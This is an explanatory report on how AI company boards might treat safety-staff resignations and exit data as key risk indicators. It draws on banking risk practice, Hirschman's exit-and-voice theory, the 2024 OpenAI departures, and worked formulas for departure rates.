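# Safety-staff departures and exit data as risk indicators for AI company boards

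## What a departure can tell a board

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety staff mainly work to study, test for, prevent or govern harm from those models. Safety staff change jobs for the same reasons as everybody else, but some have resigned in protest at how their employer handled risk. After a series of departures from OpenAI in 2024, many outsiders treated the loss of safety staff as evidence about the company.

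A company's board has, or could request, better data on departures than outsiders have. The personnel department records who left and when, and it often holds an exit interview, in which the employee gives reasons for leaving. Whether the board can use these records as a warning depends first on what a departure is evidence of.

### What a board oversees

A board supervises the executives who run a company. It appoints and can remove the chief executive, approves the strategy and the largest commitments, and oversees the risks the company takes. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary, so the relevant board is that of its parent, Alphabet. Most directors have other jobs and meet a handful of times a year. They know about the daily work mostly from what the executives show them.

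Bank regulators have set out this division of labour in unusual detail. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where bank supervisors from many countries agree common standards, publishes guidance on operational risk, meaning the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people and systems or from outside events. The committee's *Operational risk* (2026) makes the board responsible for approving a statement of how much risk the bank will accept and for monitoring whether management stays within it. Management writes the policies, carries them out and reports to the board. Its reports should cover breaches of agreed limits, emerging risks, and recent losses and their causes. They should also be short enough to use, because too much data impedes decisions as much as too little.

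This arrangement works badly when the risk lies in management's own choices. A chief executive who wants to release a model early is a poor source on which tests the company skipped. Banks partly address this problem with an independent risk function and auditors who can go directly to the board. AI companies have less settled arrangements. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute had outside experts grade nine AI companies. The reviewers found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives. They also urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group.

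A board in this position has reason to want some facts that management has not prepared for it. Resignations are an attractive source because payroll records each one, with a name and a date, whether or not anyone thinks it important.

### Key risk indicators

A key risk indicator is a number reported regularly to show that a risk may be rising. It does not measure the harm itself. Some banks, for example, count their overdue audit findings. An overdue finding causes the bank no immediate loss, but a growing number of them suggests that controls are weakening.

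A working indicator has four parts: a measure, a threshold, an owner and a response. For safety staff, the measure might be resignations over the past twelve months divided by the average number of safety staff in that period, with a threshold of 15%. The owner might be the head of personnel, who must calculate the figure the same way every quarter. The response might be a written explanation to the board's risk committee within thirty days. In a company with an average of 40 safety staff, the sixth resignation would trigger that response. If nobody has agreed on a response beforehand, people will end up debating whether six resignations is a lot.

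Banks use the same scheme. The Basel Committee surveyed 60 large banks for its 2014 *Review of the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk*, and many described indicators that they checked monthly or quarterly against preset thresholds, often coloured green, yellow and red. At the better-organised banks, the business unit that breached a threshold had to write an action plan, which the independent risk function then challenged. However, the banks rated indicators the least well implemented of all the tools in the survey, and more than half had not fully introduced them across their business lines. The banks were rating themselves, so the real position was probably no better.

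### Capacity and information

A departure may reduce the company's capacity by leaving fewer or less experienced people to do the work. It may also give the board information, because someone with inside knowledge chose to leave.

Suppose a senior engineer on a safety team of twenty retires on good terms. The engineer built the system the team uses to test models for dangerous abilities, and nobody else fully understands it. The company has lost a good deal of capacity, but the board has learned nothing about anyone's conduct. Six months later, a junior researcher resigns and writes to the chief executive that managers cut a test short to meet a launch date. That letter may be the most important document the board sees all year, even though the company has lost little capacity because a replacement can take over the researcher's tasks within weeks.

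The retirement and the resignation in protest each remove 5% of the team, but they call for very different responses. After the retirement, the board should ask about succession and hiring, and perhaps whether the company should delay a launch until somebody can run the tests properly. After the resignation in protest, it should find out whether the allegation is true, preferably through someone who does not report to the managers concerned. A board that sees only "two departures, 10%" cannot tell which response is needed.

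Many departures, such as that of a junior researcher who moves to another city, neither reduce the company's safety capacity much nor warn the board of a problem. Some do both. When the head of a safety team resigns over a disagreement about risk, the company loses its most experienced person and the board gets a warning. Dismissals and redundancies need separate handling because the company chose them. They may reduce capacity as much as a resignation does, but the board learns from them mainly about management's priorities.

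Capacity is easier to study than information because other professions also depend on experienced people to check things. For example, Richter (2025) reports in *New UB research directly links auditor turnover to decline in audit quality* that accounting firms deliver less accurate and less timely audits as more of their auditors leave. The usual starting point for studying information is a book about customers.

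### Exit, voice and the cost of leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked how managers find out that their organisation is declining. Dissatisfied customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change things, which he called voice. Managers can't miss the fall in sales when customers leave, but they have to work out the reason for it. Complaints explain what is wrong, but they take effort to make and managers can ignore them. A complaint has more force when backed by a believable threat to leave. Loyalty keeps people in place for longer and makes them more likely to speak up. Those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so exit removes the people who would have complained the loudest.

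For that reason, a falling departure rate isn't necessarily good news. Suppose that ten of a company's thirty safety researchers think it tests its models too hastily. Eight of them resign in the first year, which is 27% of the team. If the company replaces nobody, 22 researchers remain, and only two of them still object. Even if both resign in the second year, the departure rate falls to 9%. Complaints will probably fall too, although the company tests its models as hastily as before.

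Employees often raise concerns internally before they leave. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an appeal posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many risks in AI development are visible only to people with internal access. It also reports that three-quarters of those who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the matter inside their organisations. The programme pays only for information that leads to successful enforcement, so the share among all worried employees could be quite different. Still, the figure gives a board reason to ask whether a leaver raised a concern before resigning and what the company did about it.

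A board should give a resignation more weight than a complaint, partly because an employee gives up more by resigning. A researcher who resigns can lose a salary, the company of colleagues, access to models that can't be studied elsewhere, and shares that have not yet vested (the employee receives them only by staying until a set date). Economists who followed Michael Spence's 1970s work on signalling argued that an act is informative when it is harder for people who lack the quality it is supposed to reveal. A researcher who thinks the employer is behaving dangerously will give up more to leave than one who is merely bored.

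In a hypothetical example, a board thinks there is a 10% chance that the company is skipping important tests. A particular researcher who would know about it has a 10% chance of resigning this quarter if the company is skipping tests and a 4% chance if it is not, since people also resign for other reasons. The researcher resigns. Because the resignation is 2.5 times as likely if the company is skipping tests, the odds that it is doing so rise from 1:9 to 2.5:9, or about 22%.

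Suppose that a large block of shares vests next quarter. Someone with an ordinary reason for leaving will usually wait, so the 4% falls to 1%. Someone who is alarmed is less likely to wait, so the 10% falls only to 6%. A resignation is now six times as likely if the company is skipping tests, and it raises the board's probability from 10% to 40%. Had the researcher stayed, the board would have gained very little reassurance in either case, because the probability would have fallen only from 10% to about 9.5%.

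The argument is weaker for people who give up little by leaving, such as an early employee who is already rich or one whom a rival has promised to compensate for the lost shares. A costly resignation is good evidence that somebody holds a belief strongly, but the belief may still be wrong. Safety researchers disagree about which risks are serious, and a sincere person may have misjudged the tests or seen only part of them. A board that receives such a resignation has grounds to investigate but would be wrong to treat the matter as settled.

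### The precedent in banking

Banks have made limited use of staff turnover as a risk measure. Under the international capital rules known as Basel II, a large bank could use its own models to work out how much capital to hold against operational losses. Those models had to account for the bank's business environment and internal controls as well as its past losses. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* gives employee turnover as an example of what a bank might consider under that heading, alongside its rate of growth, new products, audit findings and system downtime. These factors are meant only to add some forward-looking information to a record of past losses.

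Under the rules, a bank using any such factor had to justify it as a meaningful driver of risk, drawing on experience and the judgement of the business areas affected. It also had to express the factor as a quantity others could verify where possible, give reasons for its weight, and check the results against actual losses over time. These conditions are sensible for an AI company's board too, but the banks found them hard to meet. Most had some method for capturing the factors, but few could substantiate how they had quantified the effect on capital. Most used the factors in scorecards or to develop scenarios, and much more rarely put them directly into a statistical model.

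The Basel Committee's *Operational Risk Management* (1998), based on interviews with about thirty major banks, found no clear statistical link between individual risk factors and the likelihood or size of losses, and little research that looked for one. The banks' indicators included "turnover", but the word appears to mean transaction volume, not staff departures. Large losses were too rare at any single bank to test for a link. An AI company that wants to test whether staff departures predict serious safety failures has even less data, with fewer failures and fewer companies to pool them from.

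The banking papers also address only one of the two things a departure may indicate, which is a lack of capacity. They list turnover alongside growth and system downtime as signs of an organisation under strain, where new and overstretched people make mistakes. In its current guideline, the Basel Committee likewise includes adequate staffing and training among a bank's ordinary controls, and expects business units to report when they lack the resources to assess their risks. A board that treats a resignation as a possible warning about management can draw on Hirschman's theory, but not on any comparable regulatory practice.

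### Whether anyone publishes the figure

No frontier AI company appears to publish a departure rate for its safety staff, and no company's published safety framework, the document that sets out how it will test and restrict dangerous models, appears to require one. The second claim is less certain, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. A company may still give its board this rate privately.

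Outside ratings do not fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on 37 indicators, and none of their titles refers to staff leaving or staying. The closest are in the governance section, where three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing: whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. In Hirschman's terms, these indicators cover voice rather than exit. The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire, in which 16 of the 34 questions are about whistleblowing and nine are about safety practices, frameworks and teams. Five of the nine companies returned it.

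Two of its findings show why a published departure rate would need other facts beside it. Reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company. Where leavers have signed one, outsiders may see the exit but never learn the reason. The reviewers also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A company with no safety staff would report no safety departures, so the number is of little use without the size of the team.

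If the head of personnel reports that 15% of the safety staff resigned last year, a director has no benchmark for judging whether that is high for a frontier AI company. The director has to compare it with the company's own past, its other teams, or whatever outsiders have managed to count.

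## The 2024 departures and how well they were counted

Outsiders have counted departures most closely at OpenAI. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after about 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return. Over the next year, reporters published names, dates and several totals for the safety staff who left. The totals differ mostly because reporters disagreed about who counted as safety staff.

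### The record in date order

Many of the people who left belonged to Superalignment, a team OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Others worked on policy or governance for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Three sources supply most of the names and dates. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* covered the months up to mid-May 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), published in Fortune that August, named ten people who had left. In September 2026 the Uruguayan newspaper El Observador reviewed the resignations and gave exact dates for many of them.

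| Date in 2024 | Name | Role or team | Type of exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | William Saunders | Researcher, Superalignment | Resignation |
| March | Ryan Lowe | Alignment researcher | Not reported |
| April | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Researcher, Superalignment | Dismissal |
| April | Pavel Izmailov | Researcher, Superalignment | Dismissal |
| By 17 April | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | Resignation |
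| April | Cullen O'Keefe | Policy researcher | Resignation |
| 14 May | Gretchen Krueger | Policy researcher | Resignation |
| 14 May | Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-head of Superalignment | Resignation |
| 16 May | Jan Leike | Co-head of Superalignment | Resignation |
| 31 May | Carroll Wainwright | Safety researcher | Resignation |
| 5 June | Todor Markov | AGI safety researcher | Resignation |
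| Early August | John Schulman | Co-founder | Resignation |
| By 26 August | Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda | AGI safety researchers | Resignation |
| 25 October | Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | Resignation |
| 15 November | Lilian Weng | Vice-president of research and safety | Resignation |
| 15 November | Richard Ngo | Governance researcher | Resignation |
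| 29 November | Rosie Campbell | Safety researcher, AGI Readiness | Resignation |

That makes 22 departures: 19 resignations, two dismissals and one of unknown type. OpenAI reportedly dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov for leaking information, so a count of people the company wanted to keep would presumably exclude them.

The sources give an exact date for only ten of the 22 departures, and even a well-known departure can have several dates. Leike posted on Tuesday 14 May that he had resigned, as Hetzner reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (2024). El Observador gives 16 May, which by Leike's own account was his last day. Fortune (2024) puts the announcement on Friday 17 May, when he published his reasons. A three-day gap makes no difference to an annual figure, but the six researchers whom Goldman named without dates could change a quarterly one. They left between mid-May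 and 26 August, in either the second quarter or the third, and would make up a fifth of a 30-person staff.

The autumn departures are better documented, although the announcement and the last day still fall on different dates. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Brundage announced his resignation on a Wednesday and left that Friday. Weng gave a week's public notice, according to News Minimalist's *OpenAI safety researcher Lilian Weng announces departure after seven years*. Ngo told colleagues on 13 November that he was leaving, and El Observador gives 15 November as the date he left.

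Whether Schulman belongs on the list is debatable. *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported his exit on 6 August, and Goldman counted him among the AGI safety staff who had left. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* instead grouped him with people who did not mainly work on safety, such as Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who resigned in September. Both classifications are defensible because his role changed during the year. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*, Schulman was to take over Leike's job in May, so he would have been near the top of a list of safety staff drawn up in July, though he might well have been left off one drawn up in January.

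### Counting by name

In May, Transformer counted eight departures between the attempt to remove Altman the previous November and 17 May: Saunders, Lowe, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Kokotajlo, O'Keefe, Sutskever and Leike. It relied on the leavers' own statements and other outlets' reporting, and took O'Keefe's exit date from his LinkedIn profile. It described the eight as people known for their concerns about AI safety, a looser criterion than working mainly on safety.

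The news site Vox counted at least seven departures over the same period, according to The Decoder. Its list is the same as Transformer's list of eight, but without Lowe. Someone who thought policy work fell outside safety could remove O'Keefe and include Lowe, which would also give seven. Neither list includes Krueger, although El Observador reports that she left on the same day as Sutskever. She may not have announced her departure by then.

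El Observador instead listed only people who criticised their employer publicly. That rule excludes the two dismissed researchers and Sutskever, whose farewell message did not mention safety as a reason. The list also omits Brundage and Weng. It has eight names for all of 2024, the same number Transformer had counted by May, but only Saunders, Kokotajlo and Leike appear on both lists.

A list of names can also mislead about when people left. Hetzner's article reproduced a post in which the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders had all left "over the last week or so". Saunders had left three months earlier. Four departures in a week is about thirteen times the pace of four in three months, so a director who read only the post would have badly overestimated how fast people were leaving.

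None of these totals includes the size of the group that the leavers came from. Transformer's other count does, because it starts from a fixed list. The list comes from OpenAI's December 2023 post announcing Superalignment Fast Grants, a programme to fund outside research, which credited the people who had contributed. Transformer excluded those in administration and communications, which left ten. By 17 May only three still worked at the company: Aleksander Madry, Collin Burns and Nat McAleese. Goldman's August list includes Burns, so at most two remained by then.

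Anyone can repeat this count, since the list of contributors is public. However, the ten people were not a team. They included the head of nonprofit and strategic initiatives and the head of social impact, neither of whom is obviously safety staff. With only ten people, each departure also changes the rate by ten percentage points. The count is good evidence that the group behind one prominent safety project broke up within five months, but it can't be used as a departure rate for OpenAI's safety staff.

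### Kokotajlo's estimate

The best-known figure comes from one former employee, Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. In late August he told Fortune's Goldman that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 were left. That implies about 14 departures, or 47%, which Fortune described in its headline as "nearly half".

Kokotajlo was in a good position to estimate because he had worked with these people and still had friends doing safety work at the company. But he had left four months earlier, and at least half of the departures he described happened after his own. He was also a public critic of OpenAI. Goldman's article does not explain how he arrived at either number or list the 30. The starting date is also unclear, because the article refers to both "the past several months" and an exodus during 2024.

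Both numbers are approximate, which matters with a group this small. If the group originally had between 28 and 32 members and between 15 and 17 remained, the share who left could be as low as 39% (11 of 28) or as high as 53% (17 of 32).

The published names don't quite fit the estimate either. Of the 22 people in the table, 18 had left by 26 August, four more than Kokotajlo's figures imply. If all 18 had belonged to the original 30, only 12 of that group would have remained, a loss of 60%. Kokotajlo may have started counting after the first exits or defined the group more narrowly. Excluding the two dismissed researchers and the two policy researchers, O'Keefe and Krueger, leaves exactly 14, but that could easily be a coincidence, and it would be odd for Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, to define the group that way. Goldman also reported that some of those who stayed had moved to other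 teams after OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, but did not say whether all of them were among the 16.

The estimate is still useful. Between two-fifths and three-fifths of a small group had probably left within about eight months, and no plausible correction would make that loss trivial. But the estimate is too imprecise for a board to use as a baseline for judging, say, a 35% loss.

### From "nearly half" to "more than half"

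Later reports repeated the estimate with small changes. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* rounded it to about half of the AGI safety researchers. A month after Goldman's Fortune article, Hetzner (2024) wrote in the same magazine, in *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, that half of the company's "AI safety staff" had left. In October Meyer, also in Fortune, wrote that around half of the safety-focused staff had gone, but dropped the attribution to Kokotajlo.

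The technology site Windows Central changed both the fraction and the group when it reported Kokotajlo as saying that more than half of the Superalignment team had left. He had given Goldman no figure for that team. Fortune put the team at about 25 people when OpenAI dissolved it in May, so "more than half" would mean at least 13 people had left that team alone. Windows Central also wrote that Kokotajlo left in early 2023, more than a year before he did.

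"Half of the safety staff" is a doubtful reading of what Kokotajlo said, mainly because it applies his figure of 14 departures from a group of 30, or 47%, to a much larger group. Weng's Safety Systems team alone had over 80 members in November, according to News Minimalist's summary of a TechCrunch report. If none of them were among Kokotajlo's 30, the wider safety staff numbered about 110, and his 14 departures were 13% of it. The real percentage would be higher if people also left Safety Systems that year.

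A second estimate of "half" came in May 2026, when Campbell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider article reposted by Sarkari Forms, reports her saying that about half her team had left the company rather than take another job there. Her team prepared for superhuman AI, and Courthouse News reported that she left after OpenAI had disbanded two safety teams. She spoke under oath about colleagues she knew, although as a witness for Musk's side. Her estimate does not confirm Kokotajlo's because it covers a different group.

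OpenAI's workforce also grew by 120%, from about 770 in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024, according to press reports. If Kokotajlo's figures are right, AGI safety staff made up 3.9% of the company at the start. If OpenAI hired no replacements, the remaining 16 made up 0.9% at the end. If it hired 14, the group again had 30 people, nearly half of them new, and made up 1.8% of the company. Kokotajlo's estimate is the same in both cases because it covers only the people who were there at the start.

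### What OpenAI replied

OpenAI gave no headcount in the replies that reporters printed. It did not respond to Hetzner in May. When it closed Superalignment that week, it said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Transformer. Goldman's article first appeared without comment from the company, and Fortune added a statement the next day. In it, a spokesperson said OpenAI was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about risk was crucial, but neither confirmed nor disputed that 14 of 30 people had left.

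OpenAI spoke more warmly about individual employees who left. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was excited to follow Brundage's independent policy work. After Weng resigned, OpenAI praised her research and said it was confident in the Safety Systems team, AI News reported.

If Kokotajlo's estimate had been badly wrong, OpenAI could have refuted it with two numbers from its own payroll. It did not, which is slight evidence that the estimate was not far off. The evidence is only slight because companies often refuse to discuss staffing, and a correction would have led to questions about who counted as safety staff and why the others had left.

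### Evidence from other companies

Neither Goldman's article nor Transformer's lists gave a figure for any of OpenAI's rivals, so a director can't tell from them whether OpenAI's losses were unusual, or whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind lost a larger or smaller share in 2024. Those companies, or others, may have counts.

Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) noted that Google and Meta had also reorganised their safety and responsibility teams and spread the members across the company. Everyone affected may have stayed, so these reorganisations don't establish whether anyone left. Meyer reported that at least two of the people who left OpenAI, Leike and Schulman, joined Anthropic.

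The earliest Anthropic resignation that El Observador lists is that of Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research and left in February 2026. The newspaper listed only people who made their criticism public, so other safety staff could have left quietly before then. Reporters also had a particular reason to look for departures at OpenAI after the fight over Altman, so a similar number elsewhere might have drawn less attention.

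### What the personnel files could have shown

OpenAI's board could have settled most of these disagreements with a staff roster for 1 January 2024 and a record of everyone who left or changed jobs afterwards. The roster would have given the headcount that Transformer lacked and Kokotajlo had to estimate. The departure records would have shown the last day of all 22 people and the type of exit in Lowe's case. They would also have included anyone who left without reporters noticing. Leavers were likely to stay quiet because, as The Decoder reported, they risked losing valuable shares if they broke restrictive exit agreements.

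The board could also have had its figure sooner. Nine of the people in the table had left by 17 May. If all nine were among Kokotajlo's original 30, the group had already lost 30% of its members more than three months before Fortune published his estimate. OpenAI created a safety and security committee in May to make recommendations on critical safety decisions, and that committee could have asked for the list.

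Transfers and hiring are even harder to see from outside. Madry, one of the three contributors still at OpenAI in May, lost a senior safety role in July without leaving the company. No list of leavers includes him, but his move may have affected safety work as much as a resignation would have. Hiring records would have shown whether the company was refilling the posts and how experienced the new hires were.

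However, a personnel file may not show who works on safety. Many OpenAI researchers have the title "member of technical staff" whatever they study, and a manager's name or a cost centre is only a rough guide to their work. Somebody would have had to mark the safety staff on the January roster and record later changes, including Schulman's new role in May. If management marked them only after the resignations began, it could have lowered the departure rate considerably by deciding that some of the leavers had never been safety staff.

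## Calculating a departure rate when teams grow, move and dissolve

A departure rate is the number of people who left divided by the number who could have left. Management can lower it by reclassifying leavers or by counting more people as safety staff, so a board needs a written rule for both numbers before anyone resigns.

### Who counts as safety staff

A company could define its safety staff by team, by job title, by how people spend their time, or by a list of names fixed at the start of the year.

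Counting by team is easiest because the personnel department already knows who reports to whom, but it misses everyone outside the safety teams. Suppose a researcher in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text, resigns because she thinks the company releases models too hastily. Her resignation doesn't change the rate, although the board may need to hear from her more than from anyone else who left that year. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, his warnings caught the attention of lawmakers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A team-based rate would include him only if Anthropic had placed him on a safety team.

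Merging teams can also change the departure rate. In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety, the technology site TNW reported. Suppose a company loses six of its 40 safety staff in a year, or 15%. If it then counts the whole of a merged department, including 60 other researchers, four of whom also left, the rate falls to 10% even though the number of safety departures is still six.

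Job titles don't identify safety staff at OpenAI because many researchers share the same one, and senior titles can mislead too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) discusses the exits of the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and the chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, among a run of departures from safety and alignment teams. Searching the staff list for "safety" or "alignment" would miss both. A title can also suggest a broader safety role than the person held. When Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, the company told CNN that he was not its head of safety and did not run its broader safeguards.

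Counting staff by the share of their working time spent on safety comes closest to measuring what a board wants to know. A company might have 24 people on its safety teams and 16 engineers elsewhere who each spend a quarter of their time testing models for dangerous abilities. The 16 engineers add four full-time equivalents, for a total of 28. If eight of them leave, the company loses two of the 28, or 7% of its safety work, but a rate that counts only departures from safety teams stays at zero. Few researchers keep timesheets, so somebody has to estimate the shares.

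A fixed list prevents anyone from relabelling leavers afterwards, but choosing the names still requires one of the other rules. The list also misses people who join after it is made and leave the same year, perhaps because they didn't like what they found.

As a sensible compromise, the company could make a list each 1 January of everyone who spent at least half of the previous quarter on safety work, and then freeze it. People hired later go on a separate list. Neither list would include the pretraining researcher or the eight engineers, so the company should also report, separately from the departure rate, any resignation in which the person gives safety as a reason, whatever their team.

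### Three formulas for one loss

Even with an agreed list, the same departures can produce very different percentages. For example, Kokotajlo's estimate has 30 people at the start and 16 at the end. The calculation here assumes that the fall took eight months and that OpenAI hired nobody into the group.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort loss | Members of the starting group who left ÷ size of the starting group | 14 ÷ 30 = 47% |
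| Rate on average headcount | Leavers ÷ average of opening and closing headcount | 14 ÷ 23 = 61% |
| Departures per person-year | Leavers ÷ total time the group was employed, in years | 14 ÷ 14.85 = 0.94 |

Cohort loss is the share of the people the company had in January who are now gone. It equals 100% minus cohort retention, which is 53% here.

The rate based on average headcount is higher because the denominator shrinks as people leave. If all 30 leave, the average headcount is 15 and the rate is 200%, which a director would probably mistake for an error.

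Departures per person-year also account for how long the losses took. A person-year is one person employed for a year, or two people employed for six months each. The figure of 14.85 person-years assumes that everyone still in the group was equally likely to leave at any moment, so more people left in the early months, when the group was larger. The rate is then the natural logarithm of 30/16 (0.629) divided by two-thirds of a year. If the 14 had left at even intervals, the total would be 15.33 person-years and the rate 0.91.

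A company with exact dates doesn't need this assumption, because it can add up the days. The dates can change the rate a good deal. It would be 1.18 if all 14 had left after one month, and 0.70 if they had all left on the final day.

At a rate of 0.94, about 61% of the original 30 would have left after twelve months, not 94%, because the same pace removes fewer people each month as the group shrinks. The eight-month rate on average headcount is also 61%, but this is a coincidence. Multiplying the eight-month figures by 1.5 gives 70% from cohort loss and 91% from average headcount, both too high as estimates of the share who would leave within a year.

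The three formulas give similar results in a year when a team changes little. If a team of 40 loses six long-standing members over the year and replaces each one immediately, cohort loss and the rate on average headcount are both 15%, and the company records 0.15 departures per person-year. The results diverge when a team grows or shrinks quickly, which is when a board is most likely to look at them. Cohort loss best shows how much of an experienced group has left. Departures per person-year are better for comparing periods of different lengths, or groups that people join and leave at different times.

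A departure figure is hard to interpret without the period it covers. Outsiders sometimes track the people credited on a paper as a cohort. Obsolete's *End of an Era* looked up 29 OpenAI staff credited on four papers from 2019 and 2020 and found only five still at the company in October 2024, a loss of 83%. Of the 29 people credited on the paper about AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, 13 had left by August 2026, or 45%. Spread over roughly five years in each case, these losses come to about 30% and 11% a year. Any team that steadily loses 30% of its remaining members each year will have lost 83% after five years, so the OpenAI figure need not mean a sudden collapse. Obsolete's list may also count some people twice, and it includes several who left together to found Anthropic.

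### How hiring hides a loss

Suppose the group of 30 loses 14 people and hires 20 in the same eight months. It ends with 36 members, up 20%, and the chief executive could truthfully tell the board that the company has expanded its safety staff. But only 16 of the original 30 remain, so retention is still 53%, and more than half of the current team arrived in the past eight months.

Hiring also lowers the rate when it is based on average headcount. The average is now 33, so the 14 departures give a rate of 42% instead of 61%. A company can exploit this by hiring late in the year. If a team of 30 loses nine people evenly over a year and hires 39 in mid-December, it ends the year with 60. The average of the opening and closing headcounts is 45, which gives a rate of 20%. But the team had fewer than 30 members for most of the year, and its daily average headcount of about 27 gives a rate of 33%.

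Cohort loss excludes anyone hired after the period began. If four of the 14 leavers were new hires, only ten came from the original group and retention rises to 67%, although the team still ends at 36. A company that keeps its existing staff but drives away new hires would look healthy on that measure alone, so the board should also see the retention rate for each year's hires.

Total years of experience at the company show more directly what it has lost. Suppose the original 30 had worked there for an average of three years, or 90 in total, and the 14 who left had averaged four, or 56 in total. By the end of the eight months, the 16 who stayed have added nearly 11 years and the recruits almost seven, so the team has about 51. Its experience has fallen by 43% even though headcount has risen by a fifth. This measure excludes work done elsewhere, so it undervalues a recruit who spent ten years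 on the same problems at a university or a rival. A board could also ask for years in the field, though people count those more generously.

Median tenure, the length of service of the person in the middle, takes one line to report. In the example it drops to about seven months, because recruits make up 20 of the 36. It works less well for showing the loss of a few long-serving staff. If the one person with ten years' service leaves a team of 30, the median hardly moves. It also rises if several recent recruits leave.

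A company should also report safety staff as a share of all research staff. If research staff grow from 200 to 400 while safety staff grow from 30 to 36, the share falls from 15% to 9%. Safety capacity may still be sufficient, since 36 people may be enough to test the same number of models however many colleagues build them. But the fall does show that most of the growth in research staff was outside safety. How realistic this example is depends on how fast AI companies hire.

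### Zeki Data's figures on growth and hiring

The best recent figures on this come from Zeki Data, a British company that sells data about skilled workers. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune in August, reports the results.

| Company | Annual growth of research and engineering staff | Arrivals for each departure | Period of the ratio |
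|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 | 2025 |
| Meta | Not given | 3 | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 |

Growth at these rates would outpace most safety teams. If the 200 research staff in the example grew at OpenAI's pace for eight months, to about 314, a safety team that grew from 30 to 36 over the same period would fall from 15% of the total to 11%. Its share would fall to just under 10% at Anthropic's pace and barely change at Google DeepMind's.

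The ratio of arrivals to departures depends on hiring as well as departures, so it can't be used as a departure rate. A company with 100 researchers that loses ten and hires 20 has a ratio of 2. If it loses the same ten but hires 220, the ratio is 22, even though just as many researchers left. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in 2026, which could reflect more departures, less hiring or both.

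A company's ratio of arrivals to departures can be combined with its growth to give a rough departure rate. OpenAI grew by 97% with 5.7 arrivals per departure, so for every 100 researchers at the start of a year, it lost about 21 and hired 118. Dividing the departures by average headcount gives a departure rate of 14%. The same calculation for Anthropic gives seven departures and a rate of 4%. These rates are only indications, because the growth figures appear to be averages over several years while the ratios cover 2025 alone. The calculation can't be done for DeepMind, whose ratio covers a single quarter.

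Zeki also compared the specialisms of people who had left DeepMind in the past 12 months with those of people who had joined. Specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it lost 19 of these specialists and gained 31 for every 100 leavers, which would not be the net loss Nolan calls it. Their share of the staff may have declined while their number grew. A board could also wrongly infer a net loss of safety staff if management reported only that they were 10% of leavers and 8% of joiners.

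The main limitation here is that Zeki did not separate out safety staff. It also excluded managers and executives, so the loss of a safety team's head might not appear in the figures. It used public information, which may undercount staff and probably records recent departures late, since people do not always update their profiles when they leave. The data are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check the claim in Zeki's press release that its dataset is the most accurate of its kind ever created (Zeki Data, 2025). Still, a group of 30 that lost 14 people and hired 20 would have a ratio of 1.4 hires per departure, far enough below Zeki's figure for any of the four companies that a fair amount of error would not change the comparison.

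### Transfers and closed teams

OpenAI has repeatedly closed safety teams or moved their leaders while the people involved stayed at the company. A departure rate based on company exits does not capture these changes. Calculating the rate by team may count every member of a closed team as a departure, and from the next quarter there is no team left to measure.

The better rule is to track people rather than teams. When a company closes a team, its members should stay on the frozen list, and the personnel department should record once a quarter whether each person still works mainly on safety, works on something else at the company, or has left. The board can then see both the departure rate and the loss to safety work. Suppose a company closes a team of seven, after which two members resign, three join other safety teams and two move to product work. The departure rate is two out of seven,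 or 29%, and the loss to safety work is four out of seven, or 57%, because it also counts the two who moved to product work.

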